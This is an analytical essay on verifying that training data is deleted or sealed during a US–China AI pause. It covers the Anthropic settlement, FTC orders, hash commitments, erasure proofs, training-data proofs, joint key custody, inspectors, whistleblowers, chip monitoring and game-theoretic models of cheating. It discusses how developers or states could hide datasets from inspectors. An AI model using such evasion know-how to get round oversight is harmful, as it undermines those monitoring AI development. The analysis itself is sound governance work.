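Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the court approved on 20 July 2026, requires it to destroy every file it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from those files (*Class Action Settlement Agreement*, 2025). Anthropic had 30 days from the final judgment, or until 19 August, to destroy them and certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it had done so. The destruction clause provides for no outside inspection. The duty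 to destroy the files is subject to any legal obligation to preserve them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

Even with full access, an inspector would have had trouble verifying that Anthropic had deleted every copy of the books it used for training. Anthropic had copied each book it selected into a working set, cleaned it, turned it into tokens and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. It admitted that estimating the number of copies would be impractical. An honest company could therefore overlook a copy and mistakenly certify that it had deleted everything.

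The clause also defines the files by where they came from, and Anthropic may keep its scanned copies. Anthropic had bought and scanned all nine books named in the lawsuit, so destroying the pirated files did not remove those texts from its library. An inspector who found the text of one of these books would need to know the file's history to tell whether Anthropic had broken the agreement. Anthropic had also downloaded a third pirated collection, Books3, in early 2021. It contains 196,640 books, and the clause does not name it.

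The agreement also did not cover models. One author asked the court to order their deletion, but the judge held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that this went beyond the settlement's scope. Anthropic had stated that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. According to the earlier ruling, however, it had used parts of both to train models, and its statement does not cover models it did not release commercially.

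The authors have some protection besides Anthropic's word. Their lawyers receive the certification and have good reason to question it, and the court kept the power to enforce the settlement. The authors gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025, so they could sue again if Anthropic kept using the files. No court would have similar power over states in a pause agreement.

Even with that power, the court had struggled to establish which data trained which models. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes, but withdrew it in April 2025. The two sides were still disputing this when the judge ruled on fair use two months later. Inspectors enforcing a pause would need similar records to decide which files a developer had to delete.

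### Orders to delete models and orders to keep data

American regulators have gone further than the *Bartz* settlement by requiring companies to delete models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued such an order against Everalbum, maker of the photo app Ever. The order covered any model or algorithm Everalbum had developed even partly with biometric information, such as facial features, from the app's users. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that the order also imposed reporting and compliance duties for twenty years. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, had asked for the compliance reports to be public.

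A later order applied to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected children's personal information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the companies had to delete data from accounts for which parents had not received notice and given consent, along with models built from it. They also had to tell the FTC in writing how they had notified parents, how many accounts had received notice, and that they had destroyed the rest of the data.

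The FTC could compare the account numbers with the company's other records, so they allow more checking than the *Bartz* certification does. But the evidence of destruction was still the company's own statement. Such a statement may be enough from a company that gains little from keeping old customer data and faces penalties for lying to a regulator, but it is weaker evidence from a state that believes its security depends on the data.

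Courts can also require companies to keep data, as in the 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. When a duty to preserve data conflicts with the duty to delete it, the *Bartz* settlement puts preservation first and sets no final date for deletion. If a pause agreement did the same, a single long lawsuit could keep a frontier developer's training data on its disks for years.

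### What a hash commitment proves

The parties to a pause could use a hash function to check that a dataset has not changed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

In a hash commitment, the developer keeps the dataset file and gives inspectors its hash at the start of the pause. If the developer later shows them a file with the same hash, they know the developer had exactly that file when the pause began. The developer would normally add a secret random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could test whether the dataset was identical to one they already had.

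A developer can also commit to a corpus document by document. It hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It gives that hash to the inspectors. To prove later that a document was in the corpus, the developer reveals the document and one neighbouring hash from each level. A corpus of 4 billion documents has 32 levels, so these hashes total about a kilobyte.

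Random sampling lets inspectors check a declaration without seeing the whole corpus. Suppose a developer declares that none of its documents came from a deleted model, and inspectors examine 300 documents chosen at random. If 1% of the corpus did come from such a model, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those documents, though they might not recognise it.

A hash commitment doesn't prove that the committed file is the corpus the developer used, that the developer has declared all its datasets, or that only one copy exists. It also cannot prove deletion, because a developer can keep a file and stop showing it to anyone.

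### What a proof of secure erasure proves

Computer scientists have designed tests, called proofs of secure erasure, to show that a device no longer holds its old contents. Inspectors send the device enough random numbers to fill its memory. They then choose another random number and have the device hash it together with everything it has stored. The device could not have computed this hash in advance, so a correct and prompt reply shows that it is holding all the random numbers. Because random numbers cannot be compressed, it has no room left for the old data.

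The inspectors could instead ask for a few randomly chosen blocks. If the device has used a fraction *f* of its memory to keep old data, *k* requests will expose it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

If a device kept 1% of its old contents, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting this with 300 requests. But DeepSeek-R1's training examples would fill less than 0.06% of a 30-terabyte disk, so inspectors would need about 5,300 requests for the same chance of detection. Hashing the whole memory avoids this problem but takes longer. Filling a disk of that size at 250 megabytes a second takes about 33 hours, though inspectors could test many disks at once.

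A proof of erasure works only if the inspectors know how much the device can store and have cut it off from other machines that could respond in its place. Even then, it shows only that this device is empty now, and the owner could already have copied the data elsewhere. For ordinary disks, inspectors could get the same assurance by watching them being shredded. A proof of erasure would be more useful for expensive equipment that the developer is allowed to keep using, such as the storage in a working data centre.

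### Checking which data trained a model

Before deletion, inspectors would want to confirm that they had the right files, because a developer could erase an inferior corpus in front of them and keep the one it had trained on. A proof of training data could expose this substitution. In this procedure, a developer shows that a particular dataset and training program produced a particular set of weights.

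The developer keeps the data in the order it was used, the program and its settings, and checkpoints from throughout the run. It also submits hashes of these as training proceeds, so it can't invent a training history afterwards. The inspectors choose some stretches between checkpoints at random. For each stretch, they load the first checkpoint, train on the data the developer listed, and check whether the result matches the second. They have to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

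Suppose the developer has divided a run into 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 30 of them. If the records for 100 stretches are false, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching at least one. If the records for only one are false, the chance is 3%.

That gap is serious because a pass over DeepSeek-R1's examples would take up less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training. Inspectors would do better to rerun all of post-training and only a sample of pretraining, at least when post-training is a small part of total training.

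Checking even 3% of a frontier run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 15 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would take 100,000 H100s a little over four days. Because the check would itself be a training run, the parties would have to exempt the inspectors from the cap and give them access to a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart add that both sides would have to trust the data centre not to leak the developer's code and data, which they call "a tall order".

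All these checks need both the data and the checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 checkpoints take up at least a petabyte, about 17 times the size of the corpus. A state that wanted proof of what its rival had trained on would have to let the rival keep the data and weights it could use for a rebuild until the checks were over.

Delaying deletion until then would reduce this conflict, but suspicions might arise later. If a defector claimed in the third year of a pause that a developer had hidden a second corpus, inspectors might want to check the claim against the original records, but those would already have been destroyed with inspectors watching.

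### Sealed joint custody

A sealed copy would preserve the evidence without leaving it under its owner's control. Under joint custody, the parties encrypt the data on a machine they have both inspected, erase the readable version from that machine, and divide the key so that neither can decrypt the data alone.

Dividing a key is simple. Suppose the key were a single digit, 7. One party would receive a random digit, say 4, and the other would receive 3, the digit that brings the sum to 7, ignoring any tens. The party holding the 4 learns nothing about the key, because the other digit could be anything from 0 to 9. Real keys have nearly 80 digits and can be divided the same way. A variation divides the key among three parties so that any two can open the archive, in case one refuses or loses its share.

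The encrypted files don't need a guarded vault, because they are useless without the key. The parties could keep several copies in different countries to protect against fire or seizure, and inspectors could check any copy against a hash recorded on the day of sealing. If the parties later decided to delete the data, they could destroy enough of the key shares to make every sealed copy unreadable at once, which would be far easier to witness than destroying every disk.

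Sealing would also satisfy duties to preserve evidence. If each part of the archive had its own key, the parties could jointly decrypt only the files a court needed.

Using sealed data without opening it to everyone would be harder. Scher and Thiergart describe chips with protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that can hide the data from both sides and run only code both have approved. In principle, inspectors could repeat a training run inside such an environment. But Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a determined state.

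The parties would know that the sealed copy was intact and unopened, but not whether the owner had kept another. Custody does make the rule simpler to enforce, because any readable copy outside the archive would break the agreement, whatever its owner intended to do with it. That helps only for data with no permitted use, so it would not work for most public text.

### Inspectors inside the companies

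Inspectors who came once a year would see only what a developer had prepared for them. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies all the time. They would have access to buildings and staff, and could read but not change the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

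Much of this verification would need no new equipment. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of every experiment. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations, and could then question the people involved.

Choussat and Khoja propose their inspection method for a slowdown and do not discuss deleting data, but it would also help verify deletion. Staff often use a frontier corpus, discuss it, copy it between machines and launch experiments on it. Inspectors could therefore use company records from before the agreement to learn which datasets existed and where the copies went, and check the developer's declaration against them. They could also watch for new work on data. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to see directly which abilities post-training datasets are meant to improve, such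 as coding or medical diagnosis, and to enforce limits on them.

Inspections could expose trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these already leak, because employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and because spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This may be a fair answer for research ideas, but it is weaker for the most valuable datasets, since an inspector who can read a set of reasoning records can also copy it. The thousand examples used to train s1 would fit in an email attachment. An inspection meant to reduce the number of copies could therefore give one to a rival state.

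Companies could limit the damage from theft by showing inspectors only hashes, sizes, descriptions and small random samples of the most sensitive data, but the inspectors would then know less about what they were counting. The parties would have to decide whether they feared a hidden dataset more than a stolen one, and they might decide differently for web text than for expert tasks.

Resident inspectors would also see only the sites where they were stationed. Data vendors such as Mercor may hold copies of tasks, and a state could keep an archive outside its AI companies. To detect secret projects, Choussat and Khoja propose counting chips by auditing chipmakers' production and sales records and checking them against declared clusters, satellite images and electricity use. Those checks could reveal a secret data centre but not a secret archive.

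As evidence that inspection can work, Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand. But a training corpus is more like the design of a warhead than a warhead itself, and counting the warheads on a base doesn't reveal how many copies of the design exist.

### People who know about a copy

The best chance of discovering a hidden dataset might be that someone reports it and tells inspectors where to look. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedents, and can help check many kinds of claim.

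How well this works depends on how many people know. If *n* people know about a hidden copy and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿᵗ*.

Suppose each person has a 2% chance of reporting each year, and the pause lasts five years.

| People who know | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
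| 8 | 55% |
| 50 | 99% |

The figure of eight is the number of people *DataComp-LM* credits with filtering. The percentages are only illustrative, and assuming independence is generous, because a state that could frighten one of these people into silence could probably frighten them all. But the table shows why whistleblowers are more likely to expose a training run than to expose an archive, since preparing a frontier run takes many engineers and a few disks can be looked after by one trusted person.

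Some AI workers might be willing to report violations. Choussat and Khoja note that in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter urging the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But signing a public letter is much safer than exposing a state secret, and the letter isn't evidence of what employees in China would do. An agreement could make reporting more likely by offering asylum and payment, and by guaranteeing inspectors private interviews with current and former staff.

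Interviews could also help establish which datasets a developer originally had. The people who built a corpus know roughly how large it was and where its data came from. If several of them, questioned separately, described a dataset the developer had not declared, inspectors would have good reason to ask for it.

### Monitoring the chips instead

A hidden corpus has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The parties could therefore accept that they will never find every copy and focus on the chips needed to train a model on one.

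Because few companies make AI chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips through their supply chain rather than relying on spotting secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in declared buildings and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. Each data centre's operator would keep a record of what its chips were used for. Inspectors would check this record and work out whether enough chip time was unexplained to allow a forbidden training run.

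Scher and Thiergart also see promise in limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. A chip running a finished model mostly needs to send out text, which takes far less bandwidth. The parties could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside their group. The data centre could still serve users, but its groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code, so this method would reveal few secrets.

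For training runs that the agreement allowed, chip monitoring could also cover the data. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. If developers had also committed to their permitted datasets in advance, inspectors could check that the text in the snapshots came from those datasets. This would let them enforce a rule on which data developers used without controlling which data developers stored. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research.

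Monitoring of this kind works best when the hidden dataset is a large pretraining corpus, because a developer that had secretly kept 60 terabytes of text would still need tens of thousands of chips for months to train a frontier model on it. Training spread across many smaller sites would be harder to detect, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might therefore have to watch fairly small data centres.

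Chip monitoring works much less well for post-training data and would give inspectors little help in enforcing a limit on reasoning records, because training on such data takes so little computing. Training a model with 32 billion weights once on DeepSeek-R1's examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, could do this in about a day and a half. The resulting model would be small and well short of the frontier.

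## Would deleting, sealing or sharing data make a pause more stable?

Stored data would help a state that broke a pause rebuild its models sooner, but it would also help its rival respond sooner. Deleting the data would slow both states, but if one secretly kept a copy, only the honest state would be slowed. Sealing the data under joint custody could reduce this danger, provided the honest state could get its archive back quickly.

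### Rearmament as a deterrent

Nuclear strategists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, wrote about the role of deterrence after total disarmament in 1962 and again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). In the later paper, he argued that what matters about a disarmed country is how many weapons it could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but he thought that India, having already made some, might need only a few weeks to make more. Reconstitution time is the equivalent measure for AI.

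The journalist Jonathan Schell saw the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as a reason to disarm. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, he proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their weapons and rely on their knowledge of how to make them again. McFarlane (1984) explains in a review, also titled *The Abolition*, that the more a country takes apart, the longer it would need before it could fight a nuclear war. That delay could grow from moments to months or years. A government would also know that it could rearm if the agreement failed. A reader's letter to The New York Review of Books puts the delay Schell hoped for at about a month.

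Schell's plan had no world police force. Solly Zuckerman, a former British government scientist, wrote in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that Schell expected countries to comply because they knew a breakdown would benefit nobody. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* recounts that the plan began with a freeze on arsenals and ended with missile defences. Schell still held the central idea in 2010, when he wrote in The Nation's *Reaching Zero* that the knowledge a cheat would use to break the agreement would also let other countries respond in kind, though he thought their conventional forces would be enough.

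In reply to the letter, Zuckerman wrote that no country could rearm in about a month after giving up everything it had. Schelling's objection would apply even if rearming were that fast. He expected every former nuclear power to rush to rebuild in a crisis, because the first to finish could threaten or attack the others' laboratories and stores of material. Governments would keep rebuilding plans and lists of targets ready, and "the urge to preempt would dominate". According to a Hudson Institute paper, a country that expected to rebuild more slowly than its rival would also have a reason to start earlier.

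In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) answers that Schelling overestimated how much power a handful of weapons would give their owner. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) surveys these disputes and adds practical problems, such as maintaining the skills to make weapons that nobody is building. Ford still concludes that countries could usefully replace some existing weapons with the ability to make them.

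The same disagreement arises over AI. If regaining the old frontier a few months before its rival gave a state little advantage, the rival's ability to follow would probably deter it from breaking the pause. If a short lead were decisive, stored data on both sides would make a crisis more dangerous.

### The response window in Gan's model

Gan offers a way to calculate how much time a rival has to answer. In the example, two countries have paused, with one six months behind the other, and the follower secretly resumes. Its capability *F* then grows at the rate

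d*F*/d*t* = *a* e^(γ*t*) φ + δ*G*.

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is *a*, e^(γ*t*) is the effect of growing computing power, and φ rises as better models help with research. The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. *G* is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%.

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it contributes less as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a gap that took the leader six months to open.

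A follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps doubling every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that waits before cheating starts with the same gap but more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The main example assumes that the leader can restart its own programme at once, so these figures are also how long the leader has to respond.

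Inspectors have to discover the secret programme within that window. If they would make *v* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*vw*).

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race openly. A country caught cheating gets 1.0, because its rival restarts. Cheating is then no better than complying if the chance of discovery is at least 32%, which requires

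*v* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. The minimum rate that deters cheating rises from 0.0319 findings a month at the start to 0.0667 after two years. Monitoring at a rate of *v* findings a month costs each country 27*v*, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither would pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate the window must be at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

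The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the countries would never sign. They would also never sign if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan presents the example as an illustration. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

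In the example, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the race to the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, once the leader restarted on schedule. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself. The threat of a restart deters cheating only if the leader is willing to carry it out. The scenario estimates that an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would prefer to keep waiting during the first 6.1 months of the pause, so a threat to restart in that period would not be credible.

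### Adding stored data to the model

Gan's equations have no term for stored data, but stored data could affect two of their quantities. One is the speed of the follower's research. If the follower lost its corpus and needed twice as much compute to train on a replacement, its research would slow as if it had half the chips. Because chips double every six months in the example, the loss would cancel six months of chip growth. If it needed 2.28 times as much compute, the figure used earlier for a corpus two years behind, the loss would cancel about 7.1 months.

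The other quantity is the time the leader needs to restart. A leader that deleted its reinforcement-learning tasks might have to replace some before it could make progress. Losing a web corpus would matter less at first, because the leader in this example still has its frontier model.

The table combines these effects. The dates of 18.9 and 10.9 months are Gan's. The others are not in the paper but are inferred from the same equations, assuming that the data penalty applies to all of the follower's research.

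| What happens to the data | Follower's own research | Delay to leader's restart | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | Unchanged | None | 18.9 |
| Only the follower loses it | Slower | None | 26.0 |
| Both lose it | Slower | 2 months | 18.0 |
| Only the leader loses it | Unchanged | 2 months | 10.9 |
| The leader gives the follower a better corpus | Faster | None | 11.8 |

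When both countries lose their data, deletion slows a country that cheats, but it also slows the other country's response, and the two effects almost exactly cancel out. The result would be better if the leader could restart within a month. If the follower has kept a hidden copy, deletion shortens the agreement by eight months.

Negotiators should probably give the risk of a hidden copy more weight than its overall likelihood suggests, because a state that planned to cheat would be the most likely to keep one. Honest states might keep copies too. Schelling expected responsible governments to hide some bomb material for use in a crisis, because each would have to assume the others were doing the same.

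### Four policies for two states

As a simpler example, suppose states A and B have both deleted their frontier models but still have enough chips to train new ones. With its stored data, each could rebuild in eight months, five for pretraining and three for post-training and testing. Without the data, each would need six more months to replace it. One state cheats, and the other finds out four months later and starts its own rebuild. These numbers are illustrative.

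If the states leave their data alone, the cheat finishes in month 8 and its rival in month 12, so for four months only the cheat has frontier AI. If both have deleted their data, they finish in months 14 and 18, and the cheat's lead is still four months.

Deletion gives inspectors longer to notice the rebuild. If they averaged 0.0556 findings a month, the most either country would pay for in Gan's example, their chance of discovering the rebuild before it finished would rise from 36% to 54%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a team collecting data uses few chips and is harder to detect than one training a model. And if the cheating country has kept a copy of the data, it finishes in month 8, while its rival has to wait until month 18.

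Joint custody can favor the honest state over a cheat. Suppose states A and B have sealed their data and divided each key among themselves and a neutral third party, so that any two shares can open an archive. If one state cheats, it cannot open its archive without exposing itself, so it needs 14 months to finish. The third party spends a month reviewing the evidence, then helps the honest state open its archive. The honest state finishes in month 13, a month before the cheat.

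Sharing makes no difference if the two stocks are equally good. Suppose instead that B's data is worse, so that B needs 11 months to rebuild with it, while A still needs eight. The table gives the cheat's lead in months. A negative number means the honest state finishes first.

| Policy | Equal stocks | A has better data and cheats | A has better data and B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave data alone | 4 | 7 | 1 |
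| Delete, no hidden copy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete, cheat has a copy | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Seal, no hidden copy | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Seal, cheat has a copy | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Share | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Leaving unequal stocks alone favours A. If both states started rebuilding at once, A would finish three months before B, so in a crisis B would have the incentive to start early that the Hudson Institute paper describes. Sharing or complete deletion would remove A's advantage, but A would have little reason to agree to either. Either policy would also increase the lead B could gain by cheating from one month to four. Sharing would cut B's rebuild from 11 months to eight, leaving inspectors less time to detect the work.

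Sealing gives the smallest lead in every case without a hidden copy. With equal stocks, it also removes the reward for moving first that worried Schelling. If there is a hidden copy, sealing gives a smaller lead than deletion, because the honest state has an archive to return to. But in each column the lead is one month longer than if the data were left alone.

These advantages depend on the third party. If A and B held the only two key shares, the cheat could refuse to release its share, and the honest state would be no better off than after deletion. A slow review would have a similar effect. With equal stocks and no hidden copy, the two states would finish together if the review took two months, and the cheat would finish first if it took longer. But if the review were very quick, a state might make a false accusation to get its archive back.

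Schelling had doubts about strategic escrow, a comparable arrangement for nuclear weapons in which states would store warheads under international supervision, far from their missiles. He warned that central storage would give an attacker fewer targets and that inspection would reveal the storage sites. Encrypted data is less exposed because the parties can keep copies in many countries. The weak point would be the third key-holder, whom a party trying to cheat could threaten or bribe.

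Custody could also limit safety research during the pause. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile through month 25.5 if both countries agree to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it. Some of that research needs training data, so locking all the data away could eliminate some of the extra months of cooperation that the agreement makes possible.

### Openness in Plan A

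A pause could also rely on openness. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if they don't act. In Gan's summary of the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, they declare their computing power, allow training only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

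That summary does not mention datasets, and research can be transparent without including them. A team can publish how it filtered a corpus without releasing the corpus, or explain how it grades coding tasks without releasing the tasks.

In a discussion of the plan's announcement, one critic objected that openness would spread the means of building dangerous AI. The critic argued that if researchers could communicate freely, they would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would then no longer be enough. The critic wanted researchers to hold security clearances and face criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. The critic also wanted Chinese officials and scientists to be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

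One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the evidence that a system is safe. The author was open to them if governments had the political will and could limit the harm. Another participant disputed the claim that the plan leaves algorithms alone, citing its measures to slow algorithmic progress. A third objected that if officials from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then run it without the other knowing.

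The critic's objection is stronger against publishing datasets than against publishing research. Anyone rebuilding frontier AI could train on a published dataset immediately, and nobody could recall it once others had copied it. The defence of openness is also weaker for data, because outsiders could judge much of a system's safety from descriptions, samples and auditors' reports. Sharing data only between the two governments would keep it from everyone else, but would make it easier for each of them to rebuild in secret.

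According to comments on the announcement, most AI progress in the plan's scenario comes from more computing power, while governments deliberately hold back better algorithms. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the response window, and the plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. One participant preferred a version that restricts the supply of chips and accepts slower progress in algorithms, and guessed that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. If the number of chips stayed fixed, growth in computing power would no longer shorten the window, and better data gathered during the pause would become one of the main things that still could.
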